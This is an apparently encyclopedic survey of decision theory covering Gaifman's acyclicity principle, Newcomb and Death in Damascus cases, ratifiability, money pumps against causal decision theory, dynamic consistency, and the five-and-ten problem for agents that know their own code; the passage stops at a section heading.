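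In signalling cases, the agent cares what someone else will believe about the choice. Gaifman mentions going to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, in order to show affection. The agent's reason for going refers to the choice itself, but only as something the friend will know about.

Gaifman supports the principle with a direct argument as well as the paradoxes. He argues that people can bring about A but not their own reasons for A. If Z. pays $100 for making A true, that is a reason to make it true. If he pays for *choosing* to make it true, the most anyone can do is make it true and look sincere. If Z. also had a device that detected real intentions, he could not coherently ask someone to form an intention just to have it. Kavka's billionaire asks for something very similar. An agent may use a higher-level norm to select a lower-level one, but no norm applies to itself, as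 in Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of logical types.

It follows that, while deliberating, I should not estimate how likely I am to choose each of my current options. Such an estimate is a claim about my choosing. If it helps to persuade me, it is one of my reasons, and I cannot restate it without mentioning the choosing. The exception for signalling does not apply, because the estimate has nothing to do with anyone else's beliefs. I may still predict other people's choices and my own later ones. If I have decided to toss a coin, I may also give heads a probability of 1/2, because I have already made the choice.

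Such estimates can also enter unnoticed. In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent is 50% confident that the million is in the opaque box, but only 1% confident of this on the supposition that it takes both boxes. For any events X and Y,

P(X) ≥ P(Y) − P(Y | not X).

If X is taking one box and Y is the presence of the million, the agent must be at least 49% confident that it will take one box. To rule out such estimates, Gaifman requires an agent's choices to be probabilistically independent of every event that the agent judges they have no bearing on. For Eve, this means the success of Cassandra's second prediction must be independent of her record, which Gaifman admits is a substantial demand.

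### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The ban predates Gaifman's argument for it. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that agents cannot know what they will choose while they are still deliberating, because knowing it would end the deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn went further in the 1970s and rejected even probabilities for one's current options. Levi came to agree, and summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

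Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own choices. To compare options, it needs to know how good the results of each would be, not how likely it is to choose each. He also argued that people's credences show in the bets they accept, but not when they bet on their own acts. Rabinowicz reconstructs this second argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Suppose option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 8. If a bet on A costs 6 and pays 10, doing A is now worth 9, so the agent takes the bet and does A. If the bet costs 3 and pays 5, doing A is worth only 7, so the agent declines. Both bets cost 60% of the prize, so the agent has no fixed rate at which it will bet on A.

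Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that assigning probabilities to one's own acts would make a theory of choice vacuous. An agent that prefers a to b can bet that it will do a and then do it, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize for the bet. If betting rates measure credences, the agent is certain that it will do a. Then b is no longer a real possibility for it, and the theory has no option left to rule out. Rabinowicz objects that an agent with any doubt about doing a should be wary of the bet. Levi replies that betting on a and doing it is itself one of the agent's options, which excludes such doubt. He holds that credences about one's options are useless in deliberation, not that they are contradictory in themselves.

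In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between credences and bets. Someone may be almost sure they will fall asleep tonight, but much less sure once a million dollars depends on it. An agent who is certain they will choose rationally may also not know what they will choose, because they may still have to work out which option is rational.

Hájek also thinks the ban has absurd consequences. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/2 to having red wine with dinner and starts to deliberate at seven o'clock. The ban makes this credence disappear and then return without any new evidence, which violates conditionalisation. If a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the ban also forbids him a credence about whether she will worry. And if he learns what probability an expert gives to his choosing Italy,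 he cannot defer to the expert, although deferring is part of treating someone as an expert. Hájek takes this account of experts from Gaifman.

These objections count against a ban on having the credences. But Gaifman mainly needs a ban on using them, and he says that probabilities for one's choices are harmless if they do not affect the deliberation. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, similarly describes the ban as a restriction on taking self-predictions into account. The man can then keep his credence about his wife's worrying without treating it as evidence about which holiday to take. Rabinowicz suggests that, psychologically, the part of the mind that forms beliefs might keep the prediction while the part that chooses works without it.

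*Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting an action and deciding on it with a volunteer whose actions neuroscientists can control through a brain chip. The neuroscientists say they will make the volunteer take a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and so predicts the walk, but has not decided to go. Someone who decides to act also forms a view of the future, but bases it on reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely.

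But some theories do give these credences work to do. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent starts with a credence for each option, calculates expected utilities, raises its credence in whatever looks better than the status quo, and repeats. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) presents a version for two options, in which the credence in one rises at a rate proportional to its advantage in expected utility. (The man whom Death awaits in a predicted city is a standard test of such models.)

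Suppose lending would raise Cassandra's weight to 0.85 and refusing would lower it to 0.7. The two options are equally good when the weight is about 0.73. If Eve gives lending a probability of 0.2, her average estimate of the weight is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.73. If she becomes more inclined to lend, Cassandra looks more reliable and lending looks worse, which makes her less inclined again. If she becomes less inclined, the opposite happens. She has used the second prediction and reached a stable state of mind. But she is indifferent and still has to act, and whichever option she takes, the other will then look better.

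*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* therefore gives good reason not to ban the credences themselves, but Skyrms's method does not give Eve the definite answer that Gaifman's does. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes a position between the two. It finds no argument that justifies excluding self-prediction altogether, but holds that the judgements that would guide a fully rational, strong-willed person still carry some weight for people who expect to fall short of them.

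### Koons on justified belief

In *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, Koons (2009) argues that a logical paradox lies behind several puzzles in game theory, especially those about rational agents trying to establish a reputation. The book's *Introduction* (2010) adapts Gaifman's example, in which Columna may take box A, which is empty, or box B, which holds $100, and Rowena promises her $1,000 if she chooses irrationally.

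The paradox can now arise in Columna's beliefs, before she chooses. Suppose she is justified in believing that taking A is irrational. Then she can expect $1,000 from A, so taking A is rational and she is not justified after all. Suppose instead that she is not justified in believing it. Then she has no reason to expect a bonus from A, so she is comparing an empty box with $100, which seems to justify the belief. Koons has constructed versions of the Liar in which "provable", "self-evident" and "justifiable" replace "true".

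His solution makes such terms sensitive to context. Roughly, when Columna reconsiders what she is justified in believing, "justified" no longer applies to quite the same beliefs, so her second verdict does not contradict her first. Gaifman instead removes the troublesome condition before she starts.

Acyclicity might not be enough when a choice affects the chooser's reputation. Suppose a shop sells at a loss to drive out its first competitor, hoping to discourage others. Whether this is rational depends on what later competitors will conclude from it, and that may depend on whether they think it was rational. The shop's reasons refer to its own choosing only through other people's beliefs about it. Gaifman's exception for signalling allows such reasons, so his principle does not rule out this circularity.

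### The Crocodile game

In an ancient puzzle, a crocodile seizes a child and promises the parents that it will return the child if they correctly predict what it will do, and eat the child if they are wrong.

| | The crocodile eats the child | The crocodile returns the child |
|---|---|---|
| The parents predict "You will eat our child" | They were right, so it has broken its promise | They were wrong, so it has broken its promise |
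| The parents predict "You will return our child" | They were wrong, so it has kept its promise | They were right, so it has kept its promise |

The philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis recast the puzzle as a game in a 2016 paper, which Spalding (2025) quotes at length in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In Gerogiorgakis's analysis, the equilibrium is for the parents to predict that the crocodile will eat the child and for the crocodile to do so. Whatever the crocodile does, the parents will not regret their prediction. But that prediction starts a loop in which the crocodile must return the child if it eats the child, and must eat the child if it returns the child, so its best choice keeps changing.

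Gerogiorgakis offers this as a counterexample to Gaifman. Spohn and Gaifman require that agents not assign probabilities to their own options. The parents can settle on their prediction while meeting this requirement, and they still end up in a rationality gap.

The counterexample fails. Gaifman's paradoxes involve an agent who will regret every available choice, as Adam does, and Gerogiorgakis himself says that the parents will not regret theirs. The crocodile is the one who is stuck, because once the parents have made the gloomy prediction, it can keep its promise only by returning the child if and only if it does not return the child. No act does that, whatever the crocodile's reasons are. Gaifman restricts the reasons an agent may use, but he does not claim that an agent who follows the restriction can keep every promise.

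The game also needs a definite outcome for each pair of strategies. If the crocodile eats the child after the gloomy prediction, the outcome is definite and the crocodile has broken its promise, but nothing makes its choice change from rational to irrational. If it must keep reversing what it has done, the outcome is never settled, so there are no payoffs from which to calculate an equilibrium. The game does show that reasoning without cycles can lead one agent to put another in an impossible position.

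### What acyclicity costs

Z.'s offer to Adam is genuine and affects how much money he gets. Adam would leave with $110 if he took one box on a whim, but he leaves with $20 if he follows Gaifman's advice. Gaifman can say that Z. rewards irrationality and that Adam could not earn the bonus by choosing rationally. But the principle applies only to the current choice, so if Adam heard of the offer a day early, he could reasonably look for something like Moe's drug.

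Eve's loss is harder to dismiss, because nobody is rewarding her for being irrational. Suppose Cassandra predicted only that Eve would lend the money on Monday, and suppose Clive's request is still open on Tuesday. On Monday, Eve ignores the prediction and refuses. By Tuesday, her refusal is in the past, so Gaifman allows her to use it as evidence. Cassandra's weight is now 0.7, lending has an expected utility of 0.36, and Eve lends. She has a clear verdict each day, but she has reversed her decision because of evidence that she produced and could have foreseen.

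The principle also depends heavily on which events an agent thinks its choice bears on. In Newcomb's problem, if the choice has no bearing on what is in the opaque box, Gaifman's independence requirement applies and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Yet Gaifman takes one box, arguing that after many trials in which people who took one box found a fortune, an agent cannot honestly say that its choice has no bearing on the contents, even though they are already fixed. But Cassandra's skill is also fixed before Eve decides, and he requires independence in that case. Repeated trials may justify treating the cases differently, but the principle doesn't specify how many are enough.

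Gaifman draws a similar line in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are twins, one may reason that they should cooperate because they think alike and so will probably choose alike. Gaifman rejects this reasoning as cyclic because it relies on the player's own choosing. He adds that similarity alone does not make two choices depend on each other, just as identical coins tossed in separate rooms need not land the same way. He would accept the same conclusion if other facts, described without mentioning anyone's reasons, showed that the twins' acts match. A twin may therefore act on a statistical correlation but not on the shared way of thinking, even if that way of thinking explains the correlation.

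## Do causal and evidential reasoning give stable and consistent verdicts?

Gaifman stops a choice from undermining itself by excluding that choice from the agent's reasons. Many causal decision theorists instead let an agent treat its own inclinations as evidence, so they have to say what the agent should do when that evidence keeps changing which option their theory recommends.

### Death in Damascus

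Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard case to decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will be in and will wait there. Suppose that Death predicts correctly 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses, and that surviving is worth 100 and dying 0.

If q is the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus, CDT gives staying an expected utility of 100(1 − q) and fleeing 100q. The man cannot change where Death will wait, but his intentions are evidence about it. If p is his credence that he will stay, then q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

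| The man's state of mind | q | Stay | Flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure he will stay | 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| Evenly divided | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Sure he will flee | 0.1 | 90 | 10 |

Under causal decision theory, as soon as the agent is sure of going to one city, he should go to the other. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* argues that maximising expected utility is not enough here because the rule does not specify how to use information about an option's effect on its own expected utility.

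EDT avoids the reversal because it already evaluates each city assuming the man goes there. Both cities score 10, whatever he is inclined to do. If the journey to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 10 units, fleeing scores 0 and EDT recommends staying.

### Ratifiable options and coin tosses

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, suggested in 1983 that an agent should look for a ratifiable option, one that still looks best supposing the agent has decided on it. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) defines an option a as ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility once the agent's credences are conditional on a.

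In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Someone who has decided to take one box is confident that the million is there, so they expect that taking both would bring $1,000 more. Jeffrey's theory puts ratifiable options ahead of all others and uses EDT to choose among them, so it recommends two-boxing. In the Damascus case, neither city is ratifiable, so the theory falls back on EDT and recommends that the man stay if the journey is costly.

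The man has a ratifiable option if he can toss a fair coin. If he decides to toss it, Death foresees the toss but cannot predict the result, so Death is equally likely to wait in either city. Staying, fleeing and tossing the coin are then all worth 50, so the man has no reason to change his mind.

This works because expected utility is linear in probabilities, so a random mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. Other ways of scoring gambles need not have this property. Suppose the journey reduces utility by 10 and Death, foreseeing the toss, waits in Damascus with probability 0.55. The right-hand column uses Buchak's risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p², as in the Allais example.

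| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 45 | 20.25 |
| Flee | 45 | 20.25 |
| Toss the coin | 45 | 19.01 |

The coin toss is ratifiable for an expected-utility maximiser, but a risk-averse agent of this kind would rather go straight to either city than toss the coin. So whether the man has a stable option depends partly on how he evaluates gambles, even though Death's prediction caused the instability.

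In 2014 Arif Ahmed described a different problem that expected-utility maximisers have with the coin. Suppose the journey is free again, but the man has to pay 1 unit to use the coin. Whatever his credence about where Death is, at least one city scores 50 or more, while the coin scores 49. CDT therefore never recommends paying, although the coin would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 50%. EDT recommends paying, because it assigns 49 to the coin and 10 to travelling without it.

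### Deliberating until nothing changes

Without a coin, the man can still reach a stable state of mind. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, he settles at p = 1/2, where neither city looks better. If travelling lowers his payoff by 10, he settles at p = 0.5625 and q = 0.55. He is then slightly more likely to stay, and the extra danger in Damascus cancels out the benefit of not travelling.

Frank Arntzenius held in 2008 that a rational agent's deliberation should end in such an equilibrium. The agent then has a "mixed decision", which divides credence between the acts rather than committing the agent to toss a coin. James Joyce argued in 2012 that an agent should not act on its expected utilities until it has taken account of all the free evidence about what its acts would cause, including the evidence from its own inclinations. So the man in Damascus should not flee merely because he started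 out inclined to stay. He should keep deliberating until the cities look equally good, and may then choose either.

Once he acts, the man will still wish he had gone elsewhere. Joyce answers that this regret depends on evidence the man did not have while he was deciding. This is plausible in the Damascus case, where the two cities are equally bad choices and no advice would help much, but less so where one option is much safer than the other.

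### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published the best-known case of this sort in 2007. In it, Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he also thinks hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button.

Let refraining be worth 0. Pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. If s is his credence that he is one, then

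EU(press) = 10(1 − s) − 90s = 10 − 100s.

Suppose s is 0.05 given that he refrains and 0.95 given that he presses. If he expects to refrain, pressing scores 5, so CDT requires him to press. If he expects to press, pressing scores −85, so CDT requires him to refrain. Neither option is therefore ratifiable. Most people think he should plainly refrain. EDT gives the same verdict because it assigns −85 to pressing and 0 to refraining.

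Deliberation settles where s = 0.1, which requires a credence of 1/18 in pressing. Pressing and refraining both score 0 there, so Joyce and Arntzenius can say that Paul should at least not be confident about pressing, but Joyce's view still permits either act. Critics object that the acts are not on a par, because Paul will think he has missed an expected gain of 5 if he refrains, but brought on an expected loss of 85 if he presses. The equilibrium scores don't reflect this difference because they are calculated from the credences Paul has before he settles on either act.

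A defender can reply that those are the only credences Paul has when he decides, and that a later change in them is no reason to act differently now. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised The Frustrater, a harder case for this defence. An agent may take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, that box is empty and the other contains $100. If the predictor predicted that the agent would take the envelope, each box contains $50. The agent cannot randomise.

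The expected utilities of the two boxes add up to 100 whatever the agent's credences are, so at least one is 50 or more. CDT therefore always rejects the envelope, and deliberation only makes the boxes equally attractive. Unlike in Paul's case, the safe option is impermissible at equilibrium. An agent who follows CDT nearly always opens an empty box.

These intuitions are hard to combine into a single rule, as Spencer shows with another example. A predictor puts $100 in either a white box or a black box and leaves the other empty. The agent gets the contents of whichever box it points to, plus $5 if it points with its right hand. The predictor tries to put the money in the box the agent won't choose, and is 90% accurate if the agent points with its right hand but only 50% accurate if it points with its left. Pointing with the right hand yields $15 on average and pointing with the left yields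 $50, so Spencer thinks the agent should use its left hand. Yet whichever box the agent points to, and whatever that box contains, it would get $5 more by using its right hand.

If the agent can no longer point to the black box, it will get the white box in any case. Spencer, who favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, says it should then point with its right hand and collect the extra $5. Removing options has changed which hand is better for pointing to the same box. No rule that scores each option independently of its alternatives can give both verdicts, which rules out EDT and CDT. A supporter of EDT would use the left hand in both cases, and a supporter of CDT would use the right.

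### Plans an agent can choose but not carry out

CDT's verdicts can also change when an agent splits one decision into two. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, examines a case from Ahmed's 2014 book in which an agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the prediction was right. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

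In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide between one box and two. The predictor foresees every choice, including a choice to toss the coin, but not how the coin will land. For plans that use the coin, the table gives the average over both results.

| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
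| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be a rational choice in a single decision among all possible plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each choice point. For an agent who follows CDT, the only choosable plan is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". It is worth $75 on average, and an agent who has settled on it sees no better plan. An agent who settles on any other plan does see a better one. For example, someone who settles on taking one box and betting "right" expects $125, but would then get $175 by taking two boxes and betting "wrong".

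When the choices come one after the other, the agent knows that if it decides how many boxes to take without using the coin, it will later bet that the predictor was right. An agent who intends to take one box expects $125 from doing so and only $25 from taking two, so one-boxing is now stable. Two-boxing is also stable but worth only $25. Schwarz favours a "best-equilibrium" version of CDT, which picks the stable option that is worth most if chosen. An agent following this theory takes one box, bets "right" and makes $125, so it does not carry out the only plan it could have chosen.

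The agent earns $50 less when it controls both choices at once. Schwarz explains that the extra control changes what the predictor has put in the box. An agent who chooses a whole plan cannot rationally settle on one-boxing, so it can't expect to find the $100. He also argues that the mismatch is not a flaw in CDT, because someone deciding how many boxes to take does not yet control the bet. A better plan that needs a different bet is therefore irrelevant to that decision, just as the possibility of mutual cooperation is irrelevant to a prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

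A "permissive" version of CDT, which allows any stable option, also allows the agent to carry out the coin plan. Schwarz proves that under this version, a choosable plan stays choosable as the agent follows it, as long as no relevant information arrives along the way. The best-equilibrium version lacks this guarantee. In his two-button example, the only stable plan is to press both for $10. Pressing only the first would pay $12, but an agent who planned that would see that pressing neither would then pay $15. Once the agent has pressed the first button, the $15 is no longer available and pressing only the first has become stable, so the agent doesn't press the second.

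The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raised a more serious case in a comment on Schwarz's post. An agent picks box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle A to B to C to A. If the predictor correctly foresaw which box the agent would end up with, that box is empty, the next one contains $100 and the remaining one contains a bill for $100. Suppose the agent has picked A and has credence x that it will keep it. Keeping A scores 100x − 100, and paying to exchange it scores 100x − 60. Paying scores 40 more whatever x is, so under CDT the agent should pay. The same holds for B and C, so the agent pays $60 for a box it could have picked at the start for nothing.

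Schwarz agreed that the agent must switch if the predictor can foresee how its indecision will end. He pointed out that an agent with no stable option cannot know in advance which box it will pick, so it learns something between the two stages. His proofs therefore do not apply, but the agent is still $60 worse off.

### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that makes a CDT agent buy something at a loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate.

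Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% probability of containing $3. A purchase therefore brings in 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average and costs $1, so EDT declines because it expects to lose $0.25. CDT instead uses the buyer's credences about the boxes before updating on the purchase. The seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so at least one of them contains $3. The buyer's credences that each box contains $3 therefore add up to at least 1, which means at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so CDT tells the buyer to pay $1 for it.

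Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier decision to turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday. He follows CDT, so he foresees that he will buy a box. He treats that purchase like any other event he can predict, and therefore expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have kept his money by declining both offers. An agent who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, which suggests that the problem lies in Tuesday's decision.

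### How causal theorists can reply

The seller needs to predict a CDT agent correctly only slightly more than half the time, which weakens the reply that nobody could predict one well enough. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values one box at $1.125 or more, and the seller still gains $0.10 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and has won 61% more often than it has lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The seller could perfectly predict a deterministic computer program if she knew its code.

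A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would do better. But CDT never ranks tossing it strictly above every other option, and the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either. A buyer who is sure he will take one box prefers the other, and a buyer who is sure he will take neither believes that both are full, so he prefers to take one. If the seller punishes randomising, tossing the coin isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer who has decided to toss it expects both boxes to be empty and would rather take neither.

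Causal theorists can also point out that in Newcomb's problem their theory already recommends a different choice after the prediction than before it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that change, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the box, but they find no such justification here. The seller made her prediction before both decisions, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. Only the buyer's point of view changes, since he treats his purchase as evidence about the boxes on Monday but not on Tuesday.

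Time-slice theorists say that two selves with different views can each decide rationally and together incur a sure loss, and they may be right. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, accepts this for another variant of Ahmed's bet, in which CDT can lead an agent to a sure loss of $15 when a sure gain of $25 was available. He represents the two decisions as a game between the agent's earlier and later selves. If the earlier self is evenly divided about the opaque box, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when each self judges the outcomes by its own credences.

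But Spencer shows that this defence does not cover every case. Suppose an agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter a second room and face The Frustrater. The second room contains an envelope with $40, so a rational agent should prefer that room. A CDT agent expects to reject the envelope and open an empty box, so it takes the $35. The two selves do not disagree here. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value the plan of taking a box at $50 and the plan of taking the envelope at $40, each more than $35. The $0.20 payment on Monday has the same structure. A buyer who is evenly divided between the boxes values a plan to buy either one at $0.50 and a plan to buy nothing at $0, but he still pays to avoid the offer.

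Gerard Rothfus has proposed a version of CDT that removes the difference between how causal theorists value present and future acts. The agent then prefers the second room, because it evaluates the plans that begin there by the same causal standard as its present options. Rothfus also shows that valuing present and future acts alike does not always produce the preference Spencer asks for. Even when the agent's preferences are consistent over time, CDT still requires it to take a box once it is inside. That box is almost certainly empty, and the agent could have had $35 instead.

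Changing how the buyer handles uncertainty would help more. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer that has no definite credence about what the boxes contain and scores options by their worst case, like the cautious agent with the second urn. Either box might be empty, so this buyer purchases neither, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It therefore avoids the loss without giving up the core of causal reasoning. But agents that score options this way can abandon their plans, as the agent with the urn did.

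### When evidential reasoning changes its verdict

EDT declines the boxes, but it has its own difficulties with choices made over time. Suppose an applicant will learn tonight whether she got a job, and can then go out or stay in. Going out is worth 1 more than staying in, whatever the news. She expects that she would probably stay in to prepare if hired, and go out to cheer herself up if rejected.

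| What might happen | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, stays in | 10 | 0.4 |
| Hired, goes out | 11 | 0.1 |
| Rejected, stays in | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rejected, goes out | 1 | 0.4 |

EDT assigns values to propositions, so it can rank her plans only if each plan is matched to a proposition. In 2020, Rothfus examined the simplest way to do this, which treats "if hired, stay in" as a material conditional, a statement that is false only if she is hired and doesn't stay in. The plan to stay in either way is then the proposition that she stays in, which is worth (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0)/0.5 = 8. The plan to go out either way is worth (0.1 × 11 + 0.4 × 1)/0.5 = 3. EDT ranks the plan to stay in higher because staying in is a sign that she has the job. Once she knows the result, EDT ranks going out higher.

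Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, remove the inconsistency by reading plans as indicative conditionals of a kind that the philosopher Richard Bradley described. The value of a plan is the sum of the values of its conditionals, so the best plan contains the best instruction for each piece of news. "If hired, go out" ranks above "if hired, stay in" exactly when being hired and going out ranks above being hired and staying in. The applicant will rank the options the same way after she is hired, so she plans to go out and does. Huttegger and Rothfus prove that with plans of this kind, EDT is dynamically consistent in every decision tree.

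The proof works because a plan is no longer rated higher for being evidence of good news, but an actual act of commitment can still be such evidence. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, EDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before the agent looks, but recommends two-boxing afterwards. They think this is less troubling than CDT's change between Monday and Tuesday, because seeing the money removes the evidential connection. Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, argues that EDT can also recommend changing what one will later have reason to do in another way, since it sometimes advises a student who should be studying for a test to make it the case that she shouldn't.

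Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle applies to decision trees in which the agent makes only one real choice. If it is rational to decide in advance to do X at that choice, it must also be rational to do X once the agent gets there. Weatherson thinks "What should I do if this happens?" and "This has happened, so what should I do?" are the same question. The applicant violates the principle if she reads her plans as material conditionals. The risk-averse agent in Raiffa's tree also violates it, because she plans to play safe and then gambles. Weatherson argues that the principle rules out Buchak's theory except where that theory agrees with expected utility, and that with further assumptions the principle leads to a causal theory that requires ratifiable choices.

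The principle doesn't count against CDT's recommendation to pay the seller on Monday, because that case contains two choices. It is also unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the two questions differ. For a resolute agent or a defender of the Allais preferences, a plan made in advance covers a whole gamble, while the later choice concerns only the part that remains. Weatherson acknowledges that violating the principle does not by itself expose an agent to a money pump.

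### Who should welcome free information?

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a choice, assumes that the agent's acts are not evidence about the world. Arntzenius (2008) gives a betting example in which that assumption fails. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before Mary bets, a perfect predictor offers to tell her whether she will win.

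| Bet | If she hears "You will win" | If she hears "You will lose" | Expected value without hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Red Sox | $2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

If Mary follows EDT and doesn't hear the prediction, she bets on the Yankees. If she hears it, betting on the Red Sox looks better by $1 whatever the prediction is, so she bets on them and loses 90% of the time. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to $1.40 not to hear the prediction.

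Good's argument averages the value of every act over the possible evidence using the same weights, P(e), whereas EDT uses P(e | A), which depends on the act. Mary gives "You will win" a weight of 0.9 when evaluating a bet on the Yankees and 0.1 when evaluating a bet on the Red Sox. Under EDT, an act can therefore be better after every possible message and still be worse beforehand.

*Only CDT Values Knowledge* (Nielsen, 2024) considers expected-utility theories that differ in what an agent supposes when it evaluates an act and in how it learns from evidence. It proves that, under the paper's assumptions, an agent is sure to value free information only if it learns by conditionalising and evaluates acts by a causal method called Stalnakerian imaging. This method moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the agent performs the act. Because each world's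 probability moves separately, the agent can do this for each piece of evidence and average the results using the original weights, as Good's argument requires. Conditioning on the act changes the weights, as it did for Mary.

This gives causal theorists an argument against EDT that does not rely on intuitions about Newcomb's problem. But the theorem is about gaining evidence, not options, and the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday pays to have fewer options.

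## Can an agent reason about the output of its own decision algorithm?

To evaluate an option, an agent has to suppose that it takes that option. EDT and Stalnakerian imaging both assume that there are possible worlds in which it does. If the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code, there may be no such world for an option it doesn't take, because the code and the input determine the output just as two numbers determine their sum. If the program outputs 5, the claim that it outputs 10 is provably false.

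*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent that is certain it will not do A gives A a probability of 0, so the probabilities conditional on A that EDT needs are 0/0, which is undefined. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and a program's output follows logically from its code. To compare its options, such an agent needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give.

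### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Let A be the agent's output and U its payoff. The universe is a short program that returns 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5. The agent has the code of both programs and decides as follows:

1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
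2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5.
3. Otherwise, it outputs 10.

These are material conditionals, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true if the agent does not output 10, even though one would expect the agent to find no proof of this and take the $10.

The agent can prove the misleading sentence because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and suppose it can prove that if it had a proof of P, then P would be true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable",

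□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb showed that a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove.

Now let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. With enough time, the agent finds this proof or another in which x is greater than y, so it outputs 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
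4. Since the agent does not output 10, the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The system can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step in it is valid, and P is true of this agent because the agent takes the $5. The agent's mistake is to use P to predict what would happen if it took the $10. Thinking for longer does not help, since the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

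Checking proofs carefully does not help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it only if it is valid. A malicious proof searcher can still mislead this agent by giving it a proof that is spurious but valid. The paper credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem of spurious proofs for updateless decision theory (UDT).

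Gaifman's acyclicity principle would rule out the argument, because the agent's only reason for thinking that taking the $10 yields nothing is that it takes the $5. But a program that follows the principle would need a way to tell which proofs depend on its own choice.

### Acting against proofs, and shorter searches

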